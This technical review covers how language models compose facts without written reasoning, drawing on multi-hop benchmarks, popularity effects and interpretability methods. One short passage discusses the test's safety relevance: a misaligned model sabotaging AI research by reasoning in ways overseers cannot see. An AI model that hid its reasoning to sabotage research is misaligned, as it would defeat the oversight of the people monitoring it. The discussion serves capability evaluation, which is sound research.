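Some of Greenblatt's other tests help show where the difficulty lies. In one, the model has to recall two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, and immediately give their sum. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. In a harder version, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy dropped to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%.

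These models can easily name an element when they are given its atomic number. So they can usually work out a number and write it down, but often can't use the same number to look up the next fact. The two versions don't use exactly the same facts, because the harder one leaves atomic numbers out of the sum, but that difference is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's drop of nearly 80 points.

In another test, Greenblatt put a table of the possible facts for each hop into the prompt, so that the model could look them up instead of recalling them. When he also repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The one-layer theorem also describes this case, where the functions are in the prompt, but a model with many layers has no trouble with it. The difficulty is therefore in recalling the next fact from memory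 rather than in passing a number from one hop to the next.

The second relation also affects accuracy, since Opus 4 did much better when the answers were only states and elements, even though the bridges were still numbers. A low score on questions with number bridges therefore partly reflects the second hop, which strengthens the suspicion about prize winners in SOCRATES.

### Whether such questions represent anything useful

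Asking who won a prize in the year given by an element's atomic number has little practical use, and one reader asked Greenblatt what danger the test is meant to represent. The reader doubted that a model planning to sabotage AI research, for example, would depend on facts it had never seen together in training.

Greenblatt replied that language models are surprisingly bad at these questions, which might reflect a more general weakness in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. He accepted part of the objection, saying that a misaligned model's best opportunities would probably come when the relevant information isn't in its prompt, but that the facts it needed would be much more closely related than the ones in his questions. If so, the scores may understate what a model could do with closely related facts. The 80% figure for countries also suggests this, if the "learned together"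 explanation is right.

Another reader mistook the 60% for a score without filler. Greenblatt chose it as his headline figure because models in real use usually have some surrounding text during which they can do extra computation. That is reasonable for estimating what a model could do unobserved, but the 46% scored without filler is better for comparison with other two-hop tests, which rarely use filler.

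### Why the scores can't be set side by side

GPT-4o scored 5.7% in 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%, but the two tests differ in too many ways for these scores to show a tenfold improvement at composing facts through numbers.

Greenblatt reports raw accuracy, while SOCRATES counts only questions whose facts the model knows. For recent models, this difference matters less than how guesses are handled. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the birth year of Turid Balke, a Norwegian actress born in 1921. Qwen 2 72B correctly answered Albert Einstein, but it gave the same answer when the prompt said only "In the year", so the case is excluded. If the model had answered the full question incorrectly, the case would have counted as a failure. Greenblatt doesn't exclude correct guesses, and a few percentage points from guessing would be a large share of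 a 5.7% score.

His prompts include worked examples, plus filler in the headline results, whereas SOCRATES gives only an instruction. His numbers also come from well-known facts such as the atomic numbers of elements, while most of the years in SOCRATES are birth years of people who never appear in the same document as the answer. He kept the two facts in each question unrelated but didn't search training text for leaks.

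Comparing scores within one dataset is safer than comparing them across datasets. On Greenblatt's questions, the best score rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, though hidden reasoning is the main possible source of error. Nobody seems to have published SOCRATES scores by bridge type for a 2026 model, so it is unknown whether newer models have improved as much on its year questions.

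### Later models in 2026

There is some informal evidence about newer models. A small test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol used 24 handwritten prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, with the models' written reasoning turned off. Several of the questions end by using a number as a bridge. The shortest of these is about the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. The model has to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The tester then made the question longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it:

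| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. The tester wrote many of the questions from scratch, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

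The percentages measure how reliably a model answers one particular question, though, not how many such questions it can answer, so twenty correct replies about Belgrade's airport count as one success with a number as the bridge. The tester also chose these examples because they were instructive, and describes the test as unsystematic. The test is good evidence that Astra can do more steps than Sol without writing them out, but its percentages can't be compared with the 5.7% or the 60%.

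## How entity popularity affects measured accuracy

Models may also do well on some questions because the entities involved appear often in their training data. An entity's popularity, meaning how often people write about it, can raise a two-hop score even if it doesn't help a model combine facts.

### How researchers measure popularity

Ideally, a researcher would count how often an entity appears in a model's training text. Where that text isn't public, they use substitutes, which can mislead in different ways:

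| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia article | A film released last month has many visitors but little older text about it |
| Incoming links | Links to the entity's page | Editors link some kinds of entity, such as places, more routinely than others |
| Database statements | Facts that Wikidata holds about the entity | Automatic imports add statements about obscure entities |
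| Document counts | Documents in a text collection that mention the entity | Several entities can share a name, and one entity can have several |

A whole category of entities can be popular by document count but unpopular by page views. The year 1946, for example, appears in a very large number of documents, but few people open its Wikipedia article. The same is probably true of years in general, so anyone who attributes the low scores on year questions to unpopular bridges has to specify the measure of popularity.

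*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with a measure taken from the models themselves. It is the average log-probability that a model gives to the L tokens of an entity's name:

familiarity = (1/L) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

Across 22 models, the rank correlation between familiarity and page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are thus a reasonable guide to familiarity, but a much better one for some models than for others. Familiarity is also an imperfect measure, since a model can assign high probability to a name made of ordinary words even if it has no information about the entity.

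### Evidence from one-hop questions

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 one-hop questions about 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They drew the facts at random from Wikidata so that the set would include many little-known entities. They measured the popularity of the entity named in each question by its monthly page views. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. For almost every relation, accuracy rose with the logarithm of page views. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

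Larger models did better mainly on entities with more than 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%.

Questions about which country something is in were an exception, with high accuracy at every level of popularity, probably because models could often guess the country from the name. SOCRATES uses similar relations for its country bridges but leaves out names that reveal the country, so the popularity of the head entity may affect accuracy more there than it did in PopQA.

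Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest version of the open model BLOOM scored 25% on questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

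A document can mention both entities without stating the fact. Researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

People who could read the supporting text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had lost many documents. The second model had 30% less training, which may explain a little of the drop.

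They also found a result that matters more for two-hop tests. The number of documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer, predicted accuracy across the whole set, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times. A famous entity can be part of a fact that hardly anyone writes about, and the model needs text that connects the two entities in that fact.

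A two-hop question involves three connections between entities: the fact linking the head to the bridge, the fact linking the bridge to the answer, and a possible shortcut from the head to the answer. We can't distinguish between these connections using the popularity of single entities.

### Whether newer models still know less about rare entities

*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports a test of three newer models on 600 entities, with 200 in each of three popularity groups. The measure of popularity was the number of Wikidata statements. Recall is the share of the reference facts that a model produced, and precision is the share of its statements that were correct:

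| | Low popularity | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

Recall still rises with entity popularity in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, though nearly all of the gain comes between the middle and high popularity groups. GPT-5.4 also made a larger share of errors about popular entities. Llama 4 Scout recalled so little that its recall could hardly fall for rarer entities.

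An average over all 600 entities would have hidden these differences. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues more generally that current evaluation practices obscure how models handle rare knowledge.

### Three effects on two-hop scores

Popular entities can raise a two-hop score for three reasons:

- the model is more likely to know each fact
- the model may find it easier to combine facts that it knows
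- the head and the answer are more likely to have appeared together in training text

Suppose a model combines known facts 40% of the time, whatever their popularity, and guesses correctly 2% of the time when it lacks a fact. It has learned 50% of the individual facts about obscure entities, 70% of those about moderately known ones and 90% of those about famous ones. If it learns the two facts in a question independently, 1,000 questions in each group give:

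| | Obscure | Moderately known | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 250 | 490 | 810 |
| Correct among those | 100 | 196 | 324 |
| Correct among the rest | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Raw accuracy | 11.5% | 20.6% | 32.8% |
| Composability | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Raw accuracy nearly triples although the model is no better at combining facts about famous entities. Now suppose the model has learned a direct link from head to answer for 200 of the 810 known questions about famous entities, and always gets those right. It then answers 200 + 0.4 × 610 = 444 of the 810 correctly, or 55%. An evaluator who checked the one-hop facts but not co-occurrence would wrongly conclude that popular facts are easier to combine. Removing the 200 questions brings the score back to 40%.

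Some evidence suggests that models combine certain facts more easily, but it concerns how often facts appear in combinations rather than how famous their entities are. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, models scored up to 97% on single facts about people from single-fact biographies but almost never combined those facts, so learning a fact well was not enough for combining it with another.

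*ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether models can retrieve information about entities that the prompt doesn't name. The most capable models did better on popular entities in every category, while results for models with 8 billion parameters varied in categories such as sports. The paper suggests that models form stronger associations with entities that appeared often in training. But models also know more about popular entities, so unless the test is limited to facts the model knows, higher accuracy on those entities isn't evidence that facts about them are easier to combine.

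### Varying the head, the bridge and the answer separately

A popular head makes the first fact more likely to be known and the head and answer more likely to appear in the same document. The bridge is part of both facts, so its popularity affects both. A popular answer is easier to guess, because models tend to choose well-known options, as *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports for multiple-choice questions. The same paper finds that the correct answers in MuSiQue are mostly obscure, with almost half of them in the lowest tenth of its popularity scale. A tendency to choose popular answers should therefore lower a model's accuracy on MuSiQue and raise it on a dataset whose answers are mostly large countries.

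No study of real facts seems to have varied the popularity of the starting, bridge or answer entity while holding the popularity of the other two fixed. The closest result is from *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), which trained models on artificial facts. At a point in training when accuracy on one kind of two-hop test question had reached about 50%, accuracy was higher on questions whose second fact had appeared more often in two-hop training questions. This result is for a single moment in training, so accuracy on the rarer facts might have caught up later. It also concerns how often a fact appeared in two-hop training questions, which is not the same as the popularity of an entity.

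Popularity is easiest to vary for the head entity, because many heads lead to the same bridge. An evaluator could pair "Superstition" with a little-known Stevie Wonder album track and ask for the mother of the singer of each. The two questions differ only in the song title and share the same bridge, answer and relations. The evaluator would keep only pairs where the model knows all the facts and neither song appears in a document with the mother's name. If the model answers exactly one of the two questions correctly in 30% of pairs, the evaluator would need about 230 pairs to detect a ten-point difference in accuracy with 80% power, by the standard formula for paired comparisons. Each pair should have a different singer, so that the results are independent.

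Varying the answer takes more care, because the head and the two relations determine it. The evaluator could compare people born in 1920 with equally popular people born in 1921, and ask who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in their birth year. The bridges, 1920 and 1921, should be about equally common in text, but the answers are Charles Édouard Guillaume and Albert Einstein. The evaluator would have to remove guesses, since a model may name Einstein by default.

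The effect of the bridge entity's popularity is the hardest to isolate. For questions about the mother of a song's singer, comparing famous singers with obscure ones would require songs that are equally popular and mothers who are equally well known. Famous singers tend to have famous songs, so few matched questions would remain.

### Greenblatt's test with better-known facts

Greenblatt limited one version of his dataset to questions about states and elements because he expected models to know those facts better. On this version, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Both models should have improved if better-known facts were easier to combine.

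The test is weak evidence either way. Greenblatt chose the facts by judgement instead of measuring their popularity, and he did so by dropping whole templates, including the award questions and first hops about the size of state legislatures. Dropping the award questions also removed the step of adding 1900. Any of these changes could have helped Opus 4. Greenblatt reports the one-hop check only for Opus 4.5, so some of Opus 4's gain could also come from knowing more of the single facts.

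Gemini may have scored lower because the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the questions, and its replies were already sensitive to the prompt. Greenblatt mentions this possibility but thinks it unlikely.

A cleaner test would keep the template and change only the head. For example, Lord Byron and the less famous painter Antoine Watteau both died at 36, so "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the age at which X died)?" has the same bridge (36) and answer (Eugene O'Neill) for both.

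### Why the co-occurrence filter removes popular entities

A designer who wants models to know both facts will choose well-known entities, but these are also the most likely to share a document. For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues chose facts that were probably well known, and the co-occurrence filter then removed about two thirds of the cases. They also required at least one document in Dolma to contain both the head and the bridge, and at least one to contain both the bridge and the answer. One shared document is a weak requirement, since BLOOM answered only a quarter of the questions with about ten such documents.

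Their counts for Compositional Celebrities show how strongly the choice of answer affects what the filter removes. The heads in these rows are all celebrities:

| What the question asks for | Head and answer share a document | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Birth country's name in Spanish | 97.2% | 13 of 468 |
| Birth country's name in Russian | 75.0% | 117 of 468 |
| Birth country's name in Urdu | 20.5% | 372 of 468 |
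| US president in the birth year | 98.4% | 11 of 708 |
| Nobel laureate in literature in the birth year | 87.6% | 88 of 708 |
| Masters golf champion in the birth year | 81.2% | 136 of 725 |

Spanish country names appear often in English text because many, such as Cuba and Argentina, are the same in both languages, while Urdu names rarely appear there. The filter would therefore keep 372 questions about Urdu names and 13 about Spanish ones, although most models can probably recall the Spanish names more reliably. It would also keep more questions about golfers than about presidents.

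Popular heads have the same problem. Take an answer that appears in 50,000 of 4.8 billion documents, and suppose that names share documents only by chance. The last column multiplies the chance of passing the filter by invented figures for how often a model knows both facts:

| Documents that name the head | Model knows both facts | Pair passes the filter | Usable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 99% | 20% |
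| 10,000 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 35% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Most of the usable questions have moderately well-known head entities. Famous people also have real connections to events and prizewinners, which would rule out even more questions about them. If popular facts are easier to combine, a score on the remaining questions will understate how well a model combines facts about the most famous entities.

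### Selection by what the model knows

Evaluators score only questions whose facts the model can recall, partly so that accuracy on obscure entities isn't lower just because the model lacks the facts. But the obscure facts a model can recall tend to be the ones that its training text repeated most often, so they aren't typical of obscure facts.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions about obscure entities and 1,000 about popular ones, and many training documents support both facts in 200 of the obscure questions and 800 of the popular ones. The model can recall both facts for 90% of these well-supported questions, and it combines them in half of those. For the remaining questions, it can recall both facts only 10% of the time, and it combines them in 10% of those.

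| | Obscure | Popular |
|---|---|---|
| Known, well supported | 180 | 720 |
| Known, poorly supported | 80 | 20 |
| Correct | 98 | 362 |
| Score on known questions | 38% | 49% |

Only 20% of the obscure questions are well supported, but these make up 69% of the obscure questions whose facts the model knows. On questions with known facts, the scores for popular and obscure entities differ by 11 points. If the model had known every fact and combined them at the same rates, it would have scored 18% on the obscure questions and 42% on the popular ones, a difference of 24 points. Scoring only the known questions therefore understates the effect of popularity by more than half.

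To build SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues also discarded every case with a one-hop question that all the open models got wrong. They found that these failures came either from errors in the list of accepted answers or from facts that were not popular, so this step removes less popular facts along with faulty questions.

The same selection affects comparisons between models. On SOCRATES, models that knew more single facts tended to have slightly higher latent composability. Their real advantage may be larger than the measured one, because they were probably tested on more obscure questions.

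An evaluator can reduce this selection effect by matching questions on the probability the model gives to the correct one-hop answers. In the example above, the evaluator would compare the 180 well-supported obscure questions with the 720 popular ones, and the model would score 50% on both.

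## What happens inside the model between the two hops

A model can reliably state both facts needed to answer a question and still fail to combine them. To find out why, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while processing the question. They look for signs of the bridge entity, note where in the computation those signs appear, and test whether the model uses the entity to reach the answer.

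### Layers, token positions and hidden states

A transformer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates these states in a series of layers. LLaMA 2 7B has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, never backwards. The other part, the MLP, changes each token's hidden state separately, and researchers generally think MLPs store most of a model's facts. After the last layer, an output step turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

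Two token positions matter most in the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has read enough to identify John Lennon once it reaches "Imagine", and it has to produce Yoko Ono at "is".

The simplest way to read a hidden state as words is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a state from an earlier layer and shows which tokens get high probabilities. The method gives only single tokens, and it works poorly in early layers, where the states are not yet in the same form as the final-layer states that the output step normally takes as input.

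A newer method, Patchscopes, uses the model to generate a description of a hidden state. The researcher writes a second prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x". The researcher replaces the hidden state of "x" with the one under study and has the model continue the text. If the model generates "John Lennon" and describes a musician, the state probably contained information about Lennon.

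### How a model can recall the bridge too late

A model runs through its layers once, in order, for each token it writes. Suppose a 32-layer model is given the prompt "The spouse of the singer of 'Imagine' is" and stores the fact that Lennon married Ono in layers 12 to 18. If it identifies Lennon at "Imagine" by layer 9, and attention carries this to "is" by layer 12, the model can look up the marriage. If the information reaches "is" at layer 20, the layers that store the fact have already run. The same model can easily complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because the name is in the prompt and therefore available from the first layer.

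This would explain why written reasoning helps so much. Once the model has written "John Lennon", it starts again at the first layer with the name in its text. Filler carries no result from the late layers back to the early ones, so the gains that Greenblatt measured with filler need another explanation, perhaps that the model can attempt the lookup at more positions.

### Two scores for the two hops

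In the study that introduced TwoHopFact, Yang and colleagues tested each hop separately in three sizes of LLaMA 2. For the first hop they used an entity recall score, which they measured at the last token of the descriptive mention:

recall at layer l = log P(first token of the bridge's name | hidden state at layer l)

For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the score uses a probability from the logit lens to measure how strongly the model represents "Stevie" at the end of the song title. The researchers compared this prompt with one that named a different song ("Thriller") and one that named a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, the original prompt should give the higher score in each comparison, which would happen half the time by chance.

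For the second hop they used a consistency score. It compares the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt, p2, with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p1:

consistency = ½ Σ p1 log p2 + ½ Σ p2 log p1

Each sum runs over all possible next tokens, and a higher score means the predictions are more alike. The score doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can detect a second hop even if the model has the wrong name for Wonder's mother. The researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the recall score and checked whether consistency rose too, which would again happen half the time by chance.

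These are the shares of prompts that passed each test, at whichever layer gave the highest share:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with a different head | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, compared with a different relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Larger models recalled the bridge more often but were no better at using it. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why the compositionality gap was no smaller in larger GPT-3 models.

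The first-hop score of 0.71 for the 7B model comes from its last layer, where the recall score is just the probability that "Stevie" is the next word after the song title. No attention layers remain to carry that information to the end of the prompt, so it can't affect the answer. The 0.63 is more relevant because it comes from layer 20.

The researchers also counted how often a prompt passed both tests at the same layer. The best figure for the 7B model was 0.46, compared with 0.25 by chance. But if the two tests were unrelated, we would expect up to 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45. The combined figure is therefore little evidence that the model tends to use the bridge on the same prompts where it recalls it.

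Results also vary widely among the 52 relation composition types, which is not visible in averages over all 45,595 prompts. With a different head as the comparison, the first-hop share exceeded 0.8 for 18 types in the 7B model and 34 in the 70B model. The second-hop share exceeded 0.8 for 10 types in the 7B model and 5 in the 70B model. The only two types above 0.8 at all three model sizes were the founder of a person's undergraduate university and the president of the country with a given anthem.

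In the 70B model, 12 question types (23%) passed a threshold of 0.64, which the researchers got by squaring 0.8. The paper's summary overstates this result by reporting strong evidence for up to 23% of types, with the model using both hops in more than 80% of cases. One type, which asks for the anthem of the country led by a given president, passed the threshold in every model and both comparisons, with shares between 0.66 and 0.82. Its bridge is a country, as in the SOCRATES questions that models answered best.

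The choice of entities affects the recall score because the score uses only the first token of a name. Stevie Wonder and Stevie Nicks share a first token, as do the United States and the United Kingdom. For the Republic of Artsakh, the first token is probably "Republic", which would fit dozens of countries. A high score can therefore mean that the model has recalled a different entity, or only a kind of entity.

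The score would work even less well for years, because LLaMA 2 splits numbers into single digits and so gives 1921 and 1984 the same first token. This didn't distort TwoHopFact's results, since the dataset has no year bridges, but it would make the score useless for comparing year bridges with country bridges.

### Where the bridge appears

Patchscopes avoids the first-token problem because the model can write out a whole name. The researchers behind *Hopping Too Late* used it on six models, and compared questions that each model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The table shows how often they could read each entity, and the average layer at which it first appeared, for three of the models:

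| | Bridge, at the end of the head's name | Correct answer, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, answered correctly | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, answered wrongly | 46%, layer 11.9 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, answered correctly | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, answered wrongly | 57%, layer 29.2 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B, answered correctly | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
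| Pythia 6.9B, answered wrongly | 78%, layer 4.9 | 65%, layer 13.6 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared at the head's position before the answer appeared at the end, as we would expect if the model takes the hops in order. To test whether information moves between the two positions, the researchers blocked attention from one to the other, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the reply changed. Using this test and two ways of reading hidden states, they found signs of such movement in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered cases.

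The evidence that a late bridge entity causes wrong answers is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in questions the model answered wrongly than in those it answered correctly. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

The table also shows that a readable bridge doesn't prove that the model used it. Patchscopes could read the bridge from Llama 3 8B's hidden states equally often whether the model answered correctly or not. It could read even the correct answer in 40% of the questions that this model got wrong.

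### Feeding a late hidden state back to an early layer

The same researchers introduced back-patching to test the lateness explanation more directly. They recorded a hidden state at a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the recorded state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the intervening layers a second time. A model that had identified Lennon too late to retrieve his wife's name could then do so on the second pass.

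Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. In the four Llama models, it worked slightly more often at the end of the prompt than at the head entity, which suggests that the second hop is at least as much of a problem as the first.

However, the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers produced the correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the answer by accident, at least one would do so for 39% of questions. Real attempts aren't independent, so the accidental rate could be much lower, but the reported rates are still hard to interpret without a control. One possible control is to insert states from unrelated prompts at the same pairs of layers and count how often the correct answer appears.

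Accuracy on the questions the model had already answered correctly stayed at 100%, but that also required only one pair of layers per question that left the answer correct. The researchers acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to improve a model, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

### Country and year bridges in Mistral 7B

For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to compare kinds of bridge entity in the open model Mistral 7B v0.3. They took questions whose facts the model knew and decoded its hidden states at the end of descriptions such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". Country bridges appeared in the decoded text more often than year bridges, which matches the difference in accuracy.

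This suggests that much of the trouble with years lies in the first hop. A model may recall 1984 when asked for Johansson's birth year, but not when the year is an intermediate step in a longer question. Greenblatt's tests point the other way, because his models struggled mainly with the second hop, where they had to use a number to look up the next fact. The two results come from very different models, and birth years are harder to recall than atomic numbers, so both could be right.

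Patchscopes may also produce more false detections when the bridge is a country. Liu and colleagues warn that states from early layers often produce nearly random text, in which common names such as countries can appear by chance. In *Hopping Too Late*, each source layer of a 32-layer model had 96 chances to produce the bridge, with three samples for each of 32 target layers. If random text named the United States in one of every 200 samples, the name would appear at least once in 38% of sets of 96, compared with 1% for a particular year that appeared in one of every 10,000 samples.

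Yang and colleagues reported each pair of layers separately, which makes their results less likely to be due to chance. They also replaced the "Syria" example in the second prompt with the video game *StarCraft*, so the prompt no longer listed a country. But it still described an American actor and a South Korean company, and it contained no years. A good control would count how often the method produces a wrong country, such as France for a Cambodian university, and how often it produces a wrong year.

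### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model always worked hop by hop, the answer could never appear before the bridge. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, from January 2026, Liu and colleagues report that it often does. They applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and recorded the first layer at which they could read each entity. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

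| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge, at the head entity (average layer) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Answer, at the end of the question (average layer) | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Questions where the answer appeared first | 37% | 46% | 70% |

The last row includes only the 258 of 609 correctly answered two-hop questions for which both entities were readable at some layer. Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two hops, which is true of the averages. But if the answer comes before the bridge entity in more than a third of individual cases, the simple order isn't reliable for two hops either.

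The averages for four hops are weaker evidence than they appear, because the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8 when the researchers filtered out the Patchscopes text least similar to the question. In GPT-J, the first bridge still appeared well before the answer, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5. The measure is especially vulnerable to accidental matches because it uses the earliest layer at which a name appears, and early layers produce the noisiest text.

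Liu and colleagues argue that a model follows several routes at once, so that:

P(answer) = Σ P(route) × P(answer | route)

A model can answer a two-hop question hop by hop, or it can recall likely answers directly from the context near the end of the question, before it has worked out every bridge entity. To test how much the second route matters, one study ran each question with noise added to the head entity, copied single hidden states from that run into a normal one, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer states near the end of the question mattered more than those at the head entity. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, the states near the end mattered much less.

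The direct route resembles a shortcut. It may look more common than it is because, in many MQuAKE questions, the head entity and answer appear together in Wikipedia. Repeating the measurement on SOCRATES would show whether answers still appear early when the model has probably never seen the two together.

If Liu and colleagues are right, back-patching may work because moving a late state into an early layer makes the answer easier to recall, whether or not the model identified the bridge too late. Back-patching should work under either this explanation or the late-bridge one, so we can't tell from its success which is right.

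### Attention heads that carry the bridge

*Bridge Routing Heads*, from October 2026, examines how information gets from one hop to the next. Each layer's attention part contains many attention heads, which move information separately. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 of them in total. Kim and colleagues searched this model and Qwen 2.5 72B for heads that carry the bridge towards the answer, and gave each head a score:

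score = z(first one-hop question) + z(two-hop question) − z(second one-hop question)

Each z is the head's importance for answering that kind of question, standardized across all heads. A head that carries an inferred bridge should matter when the model has to work out that Stephen Harper is a citizen of Canada, but not when "Canada" is already in the question. The researchers kept the high-scoring heads whose removal made the correct answer less likely. This left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that served all five languages tested, about 1% of each model's total. Heads that served only one language had smaller effects.

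Removing the 70 shared heads together raised the average negative log-probability of the answer from 0.72 to 2.79 on Korean questions that Llama had answered correctly. Equivalently, the geometric mean probability of the answer fell from 49% to 6%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 46%.

Kim and colleagues then doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. In Llama, this corrected between 37% and 52% of the errors, depending on the language, compared with an average of 10% for random heads. In Qwen, it corrected between 12% and 35%, compared with 5% for random heads. The models knew both facts in the language of the test, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors.

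The result also complicates the lateness explanation, since the models recovered the answer without any extra passes through their layers. In these cases, the signal may have been too weak rather than too late. But the models could already answer these questions in one language, so these failures may have been easier to fix than most. Doubling the signal also turned about 10% of Llama's correct answers and 13% of Qwen's into wrong ones.

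There is less evidence that the heads carry the bridge in particular. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes only to check the heads that served a single language, and they read the whole layer's hidden state rather than the head's own output. A head passed if the bridge appeared anywhere in the generated text in at least one trial. Requiring success in three of five trials would have cut the number of these heads from 59 to 14 in Llama and from 184 to 71 in Qwen.

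Some of the successes they list also come from questions where the head entity's name hints at the bridge. For the question about Windows Update, the model wrote about Windows XP and mentioned that Microsoft created it, so the hidden state may have contained only "Windows". For the question about James Sirius Potter, it described Harry Potter the character, although the bridge is the work of that name. The same test would be much more informative with heads such as Stephen Harper, whose name doesn't hint at the country.

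### Changing the bridge and watching the answer

Intervening on the bridge can show whether the model uses it. A popular test case is the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the bridge is Texas and the answer is Austin. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions of this kind and credits Lindsey and colleagues, among others, for earlier work on the Dallas case. An attribution graph maps how a model's internal features influence one another and the final answer. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept.

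An automated method found a group of features for the intermediate state in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the correct answer more likely. This held whether or not the model had answered the question correctly.

*ADAG* (2026) gives detailed results for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the activity of most of the listed groups left the probability of "Austin" above 94%, but two groups made a large difference:

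| Group changed | Most likely replies |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |

In the second case, the model had evidently identified the state but no longer named its capital. The small Qwen model made the same kind of error without any interference when it answered "Denmark" instead of Denmark's capital.

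In the first case, "Austin" was still the most likely reply. The group may not contain everything that represents Texas in the model, or the model may also associate Dallas directly with Austin. The question provides some of the clearest internal evidence for two-hop reasoning, but it has an obvious shortcut and would certainly fail the SOCRATES filter because the two cities appear together in so many documents.

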